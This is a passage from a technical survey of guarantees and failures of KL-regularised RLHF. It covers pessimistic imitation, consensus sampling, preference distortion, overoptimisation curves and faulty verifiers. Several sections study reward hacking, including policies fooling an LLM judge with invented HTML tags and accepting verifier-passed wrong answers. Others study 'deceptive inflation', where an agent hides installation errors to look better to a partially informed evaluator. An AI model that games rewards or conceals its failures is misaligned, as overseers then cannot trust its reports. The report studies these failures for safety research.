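The bound is extremely loose. In a toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three demanding clients, with about half a million models of the human agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 random seeds, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. But the example guarantees that the true agent is among the models, and each model has only 12 parameters.

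That assumption is the main weakness when the trusted behaviour comes from real people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda write that it is infeasible in many contexts, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They think a good enough approximation may suffice but do not prove this. Setting α also requires an estimate of w, the prior weight of the unknown truth, and they offer no general way to get one.

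The imitator is also intractable. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate it for a language model, so they could not test the proposed fix. An ensemble of models might stand in for the plausible set, but the researchers hesitate to recommend using one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also note that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can exceed human performance.

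### Methods that can run today

Consensus sampling applies a similar minimum to a handful of existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, take k models and suppose that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(mean of the s lowest probabilities for that response) / (mean of all k probabilities).

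If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. With s = 1, the probability of each accepted response is its lowest probability under any of the models, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole responses.

For any set of harmful responses, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The guarantee requires safe models, but no posterior or definition of harm. The algorithm is useful only if the safe models' outputs overlap. Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap, the sum over all responses of the lower of their two probabilities, is 0.2. The algorithm then gives no answer with probability at most 0.9^R, or 35% for R = 10. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may be exponentially small for long texts from language models. They expect more overlap for short or tightly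 specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions.

Their image experiment used 30 prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer 37% of the time at R = 1, but always gave one at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe pictures still reaches 12%. The hidden-number source was also easy to exclude, because it gave all its probability to its own picture and the other sources gave that picture very little. None of this involved reinforcement learning, so a consensus of models remains untested as a reference policy. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to exclude models it identifies as unsafe for a given task, and claims a controllable limit on risk.

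Other work also has the agent ask for help, but does not use a Bayesian posterior. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting.

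*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also seek reward and cannot undo their mistakes. The agent asks its mentor for help when a situation is too far from any it has seen. This assumes that what it learned in one state carries over to similar states. Both its regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states. But for states with n dimensions, the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret per step takes about four million times as many steps. A language agent would also need a reliable way to measure how similar situations are.

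In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) move the caution from the reference policy to a separate check on each action. They estimate a bound on the probability that an action violates a safety specification, allowing for the possibility that several hypotheses about the world are plausible. They end with open problems that researchers would have to solve before such a bound could serve as a practical guardrail.

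## When human feedback does not determine the right reward

The coverage guarantees assume that more comparisons can reduce reward errors. But even a reward model that predicted every human choice probability exactly could rank responses wrongly if those choices don't reveal the true reward. This can happen when people disagree or can't see everything the model did.

### People who want different things

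Suppose each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and the true reward is the average utility across users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and prefers x to y with probability

σ(κ · [u(x) − u(y)]).

They call κ the temperature and write it as β, but this report already uses β for the strength of the penalty. A larger κ means more consistent choices. At κ = 5, a user prefers a response worth 1 to a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. Standard RLHF ignores differences between users and fits a single reward to all their choices.

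Suppose κ = 5 and users compare two responses, A and B. For 18% of users, A has utility 1 and B has utility 0. For the other 82%, A has utility 0 and B has utility 0.1. The average utility of A is 0.18, more than twice B's 0.082. But B wins 51.2% of comparisons, so with unlimited data RLHF gives B a reward 0.046 higher than A's.

The cause is the shape of the logistic function, which is nearly straight for small differences in utility and flattens for large ones. A utility gap of 1 moves the choice probability 49 percentage points from 50%, only four times as far as a gap of 0.1 does, so the minority's strong preference counts for too little.

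A better fit would not fix this. If all users were alike and found B better by 0.009, B would also win 51.2% of comparisons, and B would be the better response for them. With one comparison per user, the two populations produce identical data.

Staying near the reference policy reduces the loss in utility but doesn't remove it. If the reference gives each response half the time, its average utility is 0.131. The KL-regularised optimum gives B 61% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01, with average utilities of 0.120 and 0.083. Every finite β makes the policy worse than the reference, because the learned reward is higher for B, which has the lower average utility.

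Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion. This is the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case over user populations. If a KL limit applies, the best policy must respect it too. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

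D(κ) = κ / (4σ(κ) − 2),

which is 2.5 at κ = 5 and approaches κ/2 as κ grows.

Asking each user several questions can help, because users who choose A every time would stand out from users who are nearly indifferent. RLHF pools the answers, so it cannot use this difference, and the lower bound still applies to it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that, for methods that can use it, full feedback from each type of user is enough to learn the optimal policy eventually, but no loss function that trains the policy directly can do so while using data efficiently.

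### A KL limit can make the loss much larger

If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, RLHF without a KL limit chooses the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most D(κ)². With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

The construction has three responses, A, B and C. Suppose that κ = 10 and that one user in 2,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The average utilities are almost 1 for C, almost 0.1 for A and 0.0005 for B.

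Suppose also that C is 10,000 times as common in the comparison data as A or B, so that A and B are almost always compared with C and rarely with each other. The majority picks A over C about once in 8,100 comparisons, and B over C once in 22,000. But the tiny minority almost always picks B over C, which raises B's overall win rate against C to 0.055%, compared with 0.037% for A. The fitted reward is therefore about 0.25 higher for B than for A, even though people prefer A to B 73% of the time when they compare the two directly.

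This error would be harmless if training could move freely to C, which has the highest reward and the highest utility. But if the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and C with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a KL divergence limit of ln 2 (0.69 nats) allows training to move probability from A to B but not to move any useful amount to C. RLHF then gives B 99.9% of the time and gets an average utility of 0.0006. The best policy within the limit gives A and gets 0.1, about 166 times as much.

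The reference policy's average utility is 0.05, so training also fails the no-harm standard. Tightening the limit to 0.1 nats reduces the damage, leaving an average utility of 0.028, but training still moves the policy towards the worse response.

The table compares the bounds. The last column uses the same construction with the smallest minority that still puts B above A.

| κ | Lower bound for any method, D(κ) | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit | RLHF with a KL limit, at least |
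|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 641 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 56 | 63,000 |

The exponential growth matters most when people very consistently choose the better of two responses that differ greatly in value. At κ = 10, a user would choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only once in 22,000 comparisons. At κ = 5, the construction's loss is only 3.5 times the lower bound.

Another method avoids the exponential loss. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) fits no reward and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. (The earlier impossibility result for such goals concerned responses missing from the data, while here every pair keeps appearing as the data grow.) For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

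σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (κ/4) · u − (σ(κ) − ½) · v.

Let u be the utility of a response from the NLHF policy and v the utility of a response from the best policy within the limit. NLHF wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side, averaged over users and responses, is at least zero. Rearranging gives a distortion of at most D(κ), which matches the lower bound exactly.

Even this optimal result allows NLHF to produce lower average utility than the reference policy. The reference policy is always within the KL limit, so NLHF is guaranteed at least 1/D(κ) of the reference's average utility, which is only 39% at κ = 5.

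### Where the comparisons came from

The exponential result relies on comparisons that are very different from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original, attributes the exponential growth to this mismatch. Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of penalty strength, the distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors, with matching upper and lower bounds. Without a mismatch, it is of order κ, the best possible growth rate.

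The example shows how much the mismatch matters. The log-ratio for C is about 230. If the reference policy produced C one time in a million instead, the log-ratio would be 13.8, and RLHF would use its KL budget to make C more common. Average utility would reach 0.105, compared with a best possible 0.128, and the distortion would fall from 166 to 1.2.

Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, so their bound does not show that RLHF is safe without it. Even crude clipping can greatly reduce distortion. In the example, A scores 7.8 below C, and B scores 7.6 below C. Setting a minimum reward 5 below the top score would give A and B equal rewards, so RLHF would no longer favour B over A, and the distortion at the original mismatch would drop from 166 to about 1.9.

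Without a mismatch, the theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* still allows RLHF a loss proportional to κ. This is a weaker guarantee than the one in the paper's lay summary, which describes RLHF in this case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The two-response example has no mismatch if the comparisons come from its 50/50 reference, and RLHF still loses more than half of the achievable utility at small β.

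A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's responses. Another model's responses may differ from these more than they appear to, because small differences per token add up over a long response. How the developer pairs responses also matters. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed κ.

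Knowing who the users are can remove part of the ambiguity. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user who want opposite responses. Any policy that treats both types the same has an average utility of 0.5, while one that depends on the user's type can reach 1. The paper's algorithm learns a policy that depends on group membership and matches the D(κ) bound for every specified group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, that group's distortion approaches 1.

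Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person and keeping the policy within 0.5 nats of a uniform reference policy. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF trained on everyone and 1.12 for the reference policy. Training on the whole population raised average utility but left several groups worse off than under the reference policy. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data.

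### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Human feedback can mislead even without disagreement. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes a single evaluator with a fixed reward function who sees only part of an agent's behaviour. For example, a software agent might run hundreds of commands while the evaluator reads only a log.

Let s be the full sequence of events, o(s) what the evaluator observes, and r(s) the true reward. The evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which events s′ could have produced the observation, and compares sequences by their expected reward under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data learns

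r̂(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) · r(s′),

up to a constant. Training therefore maximises how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

The gap between appearance and reality has two parts. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's reward, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻(π) the average underestimate. With Ĵ for the mean learned reward and J for the mean true reward,

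Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Suppose RLHF finds a policy that maximises Ĵ but not J, and that no truly optimal policy maximises Ĵ. The trained policy then looks better than a truly optimal one but is worse, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. Lang and colleagues call higher overestimation deceptive inflation and lower underestimation overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to make a good impression. Both terms describe the evaluator's errors, not the agent's intentions.

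In their example of concealment, an agent must install a piece of software and can suppress error messages. The following numbers are illustrative. An installation succeeds half the time and is then worth 5. A failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user will not know what went wrong. Skipping the task is worth 0. After a hidden failure or a skipped task, the log is empty, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, which is better than the −1 for a visible error.

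| Behaviour | True mean reward | Apparent mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Install with errors hidden | 1 | 2.2 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, but it would not if the evaluator thought hiding was more than one-third likely. An evaluator who knew which policy produced the log and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled. The problem arises because the evaluator's beliefs don't reflect how training has changed the policy.

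More suspicion can cause the opposite failure. In the example of overjustification, a successful installation leaves an empty log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes. Suppose installation succeeds 90% of the time, and a success is worth 5 without detailed logging and 4 with it, a visible failure is worth −1, and skipping installation is worth 0. Installing without detailed logging is best, with a true mean of 4.4 compared with 3.5 with detailed logging.

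If the evaluator thinks an empty log means success half the time, an empty log looks worth 2.5. The quiet installation then appears to earn 2.15 on average, skipping the task appears to earn 2.5, and the detailed installation earns a fully visible 3.5, so RLHF favours the detailed installation. If the evaluator instead thinks an empty log means success 80% of the time, it looks worth 4 and RLHF favours skipping the task. The quiet installation never looks best, whatever the evaluator believes about empty logs, because skipping always produces the same empty log without any risk of a visible failure.

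### What the penalty does about concealment

Lang and colleagues prove their theorem for training without a KL penalty. To see what a penalty would change, suppose the reference policy in the first example installs with errors visible 90% of the time, skips 9% of the time and hides errors 1% of the time.

| Policy | Hides errors | Apparent mean reward | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.77 | 1.81 |
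| Optimum, β = 1 | 1.3% | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 7.6% | 2.02 | 1.92 |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 38% | 2.08 | 1.62 |
| Optimum, β = 0.02 | 99.6% | 2.20 | 1.00 |

A strong penalty helps here. At β = 1, the policy improves by mostly learning not to skip, because the evaluator judges skipping correctly. It still rarely hides errors, because the reference policy rarely does. When β is reduced to 0.05, training makes the policy worse than the reference.

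The penalty does not distinguish between the two changes, since both raise the learned reward. More data would not help either. If a developer lowered β in proportion to 1/√n, as χPO does by default, quadrupling the data could take β from 0.1 to 0.05 and raise concealment from 8% to 38%. Pessimism about poorly covered responses fails for the same reason. Its allowance for uncertainty shrinks as the evaluator sees more empty logs, leaving the reward that the evaluator mistakenly assigns to them.

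### What knowing the evaluator's beliefs would recover

A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them, at least in part. From the evaluator's choices, it could infer the average of r under the belief that each observation produces, up to a constant shared by all observations. Two reward functions with the same averages lead to the same choices, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to r that leave all these averages the same and that a sum of rewards for individual states could produce.

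In the concealment example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator who sees a success thinks there is a 10% chance that errors were suppressed. The data then show only that

0.9 · r(success, errors visible) + 0.1 · r(success, errors suppressed) = 5.

Values of 5 and 5 satisfy this equation, but so do 4 and 14. Under the second pair, suppressing errors would earn an average reward of 5.5, while leaving them visible would earn only 1.5. Even a learner with unlimited data and a perfect model of the evaluator could not rule out the second pair. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would.

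The ambiguity disappears in other tasks, such as the full version of the logging example, in which the agent installs two packages in turn. There, a sequence's reward must be the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through, and any nonzero change of that form alters at least one of the averages. Knowing the beliefs therefore determines the reward of every sequence up to a constant, and hence the optimal policy.

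Lang and colleagues checked this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Across four settings of the two examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors, which the ambiguity allows. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

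In practice, the developer would know evaluators' beliefs only approximately. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But the correction requires a probability for every sequence of events given every observation, and these probabilities can differ between evaluators. People do not form such detailed beliefs about complex environments. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them.

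They also suggest changing what evaluators can see, such as by mixing quick judgements of partial logs with some slower judgements of the full record. In the concealment example, evaluators who saw the full record could distinguish the two kinds of success, which would supply the missing equation. Letting evaluators question the model about what it did could serve the same purpose, but only if its answers reliably reflected the information it had, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

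## What training runs show about the penalty

If people's choices don't determine the true reward, an experiment needs another way to tell whether training has improved a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the policies' scores under the large model throughout.

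### The overoptimisation curves

The large model, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward model, had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The proxies had between three million and three billion parameters. Most policies had 1.2 billion, and the researchers optimised them with best-of-n sampling or PPO, usually with no KL penalty.

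The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but here β is the strength of the penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

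The formulas also show how much gain is lost when the KL limit is badly chosen. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and at x times the peak distance it is x(1 − ln x) times the peak gain. A policy with twice the peak's KL divergence therefore keeps 92% of the gain, and one with half keeps 95%, so a roughly tuned limit can do well on average. At 7.4 times the peak's divergence the gain is zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one training started from. For best-of-n, the gain reaches zero at four times the peak's divergence.

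With larger proxies, the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed constant across proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. For example, if a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79 standard deviations of gold score.

More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the coefficients. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one.

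Independent, normally distributed reward errors would only have slowed the rise in gold score, as shown earlier. The score fell, so the errors in these experiments were of a more harmful kind. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### What the penalty changed

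In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which they compare to early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

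They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The runs without a penalty were also partly constrained, because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version.

If the penalty works like early stopping, how much it helps depends on where training stops. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and six billion parameters, but the peak moved with the size of the proxy. A developer without a gold score cannot locate the peak or tell from the proxy score that training has passed it.

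A KL limit tuned for one training method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. They point out that some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward.

Real RLHF is harder in some ways than these experiments. The gold labels had no noise, and the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, which might have made their judgements more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Gao and colleagues also exclude any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The curves show average scores, so they are little help in judging rare harms.

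### Later measurements of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve describes methods that train no separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements were used instead of a gold score, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

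Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses are candidate answers to any given prompt. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference can then gain at most

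σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the earlier bound for normal rewards. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. With p = 1 and the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, increasing the KL budget beyond 11.8 nats cannot raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would increase this threshold only to 14.1 nats. With the original number of comparisons and p = 0.01, it would be 7.2 nats.

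Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant. The results are therefore strong evidence that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

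The theorem limits gains but does not rule out losses. Aouad and colleagues prove their matching lower bound using a proxy equal to the average true reward given the comparisons. Optimising that proxy harder can never lower the mean true reward, so in their model the true reward levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues involved no reinforcement learning or human preferences. They selected or reweighted responses from a pool of 8,192 per prompt, which would contain a one-in-a-million response less than 1% of the time.

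### Flat optima as a replacement for the penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose dropping the KL penalty and steering training towards policies on which the learned reward is accurate. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

Ĵ(π) − γ · ‖∇Ĵ(π)‖²,

where Ĵ is the mean learned reward, γ sets the strength, and the gradient is taken with respect to the policy network's parameters. The second term is large wherever a small change in the parameters would change the score sharply.

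The argument is that penalising the gradient leads training to flat maxima, where nearby parameters give almost the same score. Around a flat maximum, similar responses rarely get very different learned rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a learned reward that jumps between two of them must be wrong about at least one.

The last step can be made exact. Suppose the true rewards of two responses at distance δ differ by at most Lδ, but their learned rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces such a pair with probability P, the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

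2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P,

where σ is the logistic function. With Lδ = 1, K = 3 and P = 10%, that is about 0.01 nats.

The proof for the middle step assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy is a normal distribution around some mean response, and that the learned reward is smooth. Text does not fit this description well, since adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. Ackermann and colleagues say the distance between responses would have to reflect meaning, and that such a distance is hard to define for language models.

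The argument shows that a sharp learned reward is inaccurate, but a flat one can be inaccurate too. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this happen.

Suppose a single parameter sets the probability q of the one-in-a-million bad response from earlier through the logistic function. The mean learned reward is 20q and its gradient is 20q(1 − q), which is close to zero both at the reference policy and at a policy that always gives the bad response. The regularised objective therefore approaches its maximum as q goes to 1, whatever γ is. But the gradient is large in between, so regularisation can still stop training before q gets there. With γ = 1, small steps from the reference policy would stop at about q = 2.7%, which is much better than 100% but still 27,000 times the original rate.

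In experiments, gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. The first three rows show win rates against reference answers to general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1-nano, which also supplied the preferences for training. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For these problems, the reward came from either an exact check of the answer and its format or a small language model that was given the correct answer.

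| Task and model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, exact check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, exact check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
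| Maths, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty's effect depended on the reward. When the reward came from the exact check, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy by eight points. When a model was the judge, accuracy improved greatly with the penalty and collapsed to 1.9% without it. Without regularisation, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The 0.5B mathematics results are averages over three seeds, but the 1.5B ones have no measure of spread.

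Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy they periodically replaced with the current policy. With exact optimisation, this would only amount to a weaker penalty, as shown earlier. In practice, it raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength matched its gold scores. It made no real difference for the largest Qwen model they tried. The Pythia result shows that the path training takes matters as well as the objective, which qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score depends only on the KL divergence.

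### When an automatic verifier makes mistakes

The mathematics experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. A faulty verifier differs from a reward learned from people. Its mistakes usually come from something the check leaves out, such as an untested input to a program, and its reward is often either 0 or 1, which rules out heavy tails. Studies of faulty verifiers are still useful here because the experimenters know the correct answers and the training objective has the same form.

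With a reward of 1 for every accepted answer and 0 for the rest, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by e^(1/β), correct or not. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 30% of the time, wrong answers that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, these rates become 62%, 21% and 17%. Accepted errors have doubled, but they still make up a quarter of all accepted answers.

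Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that verifier feedback alone cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. Suppose the verifier accepts both A and B, but only one is correct. The training record is the same whichever one is correct, so any method that makes B rarer may be removing the correct answer. A KL penalty depends only on the trained and reference policies, so it is also the same in both cases. It can limit how far the policy moves but cannot steer it towards the correct answer.

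This worst-case result assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that nothing else indicates which accepted answers are right. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

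The researchers solved the problem by auditing a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct each update. Accuracy then reached 95.2%. In one of their simpler simulations, accepted errors became more common with gradient regularisation.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a case where the KL penalty did harm. They trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, which let them calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. The researchers measured the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over problems.

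In one setting, the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. Training without a penalty reduced the hack fraction from about 0.13 to 0.025. The same network handled all the problems, so when it gave one problem's accepted wrong answer to another problem, the verifier rejected it, and the update made that answer less likely on every problem.

A penalty of β = 0.3 removed this benefit. The hack fraction stayed at its starting value, as the formula for the exact optimum predicts, and accuracy was 0.821 instead of 0.978, averaged over 10 seeds. Of this difference of about 16 percentage points, roughly ten were wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The rest were answers it rejected, because the penalty also limits improvement on problems the model rarely solved before training.

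When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, one common training method raised the hack fraction by 0.66, so keeping the starting fraction would have been much better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of correct and incorrect accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. They had deliberately taught the model the wrong answers beforehand, and whether hacking rose or fell sometimes depended on the learning rate, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large models.

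### Which training recipes keep the penalty

A KL penalty can be worth using without a guarantee. A developer with a trusted measure of quality can try several strengths and keep the best. Gao and colleagues had a gold score for this purpose, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to tune the penalties in their five environments. A guarantee would have to identify a safe strength without such a measure. Experiments have not found one strength that works in every setting. A penalty of 0.3 was too strong in Li and colleagues' first setting, and Cohen and colleagues found no constant penalty that worked in their Mixtral experiment.

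Developers have recently differed on whether to use the penalty, especially for tasks where a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, as part of a general move to let policies depart further from the base model. The developers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable. Neither reason involves a bound on harmful behaviour.

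Some newer methods for RLHF also omit the penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) adjust the reward to allow for its possible errors and use KL divergence only to measure how far the policy has drifted (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Simply removing the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model acting as judge. Ackermann and colleagues warn that doing so invites reward hacking, which occurred in their own runs with a model as judge.

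## Safeguards that replace one assumption with another

A guarantee that doesn't rely on the KL penalty needs some other assumption. χPO relies on coverage and bounded implicit rewards, and the pessimistic imitator relies on having the true demonstrator among its models. Developers can also change the training objective to allow for reward errors, test the finished model before releasing it, or collect new labels during training. Each of these safeguards needs its own assumption, some much easier to check than others.

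### Minimising worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues train against a whole set of possible reward functions instead of only the learned one. They define the set with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must change to become another. The distributions here are over reward functions, because users may value the same response differently. Only the average reward affects a policy's value, so the set has a simple form. For each prompt, it contains every average reward function s with

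Σ_y |s(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ η,

where the sum runs over all possible responses and η is an error budget. (Wang and colleagues call it δ.)

A common way to use such a set is to maximise the worst-case value, the lowest mean reward that any s in the set gives the policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng did this for correlated rewards. Wang and colleagues instead minimised the worst-case regret, the most by which the policy's mean reward can fall short of the best policy's under the same s.

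The two goals lead to different policies because an adversary would attack them differently. To lower a policy's value, the adversary subtracts η from the reward of its most probable response, however highly that response ranks. To raise its regret, the adversary adds η to a high-scoring response that the policy gives too rarely. The worst-case regret is therefore

η + max_y [r̂(y) − η · π(y)] − E_π[r̂(y)].

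Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The exact solutions give them the following probabilities.

| Budget η | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 53%, 43%, 3% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

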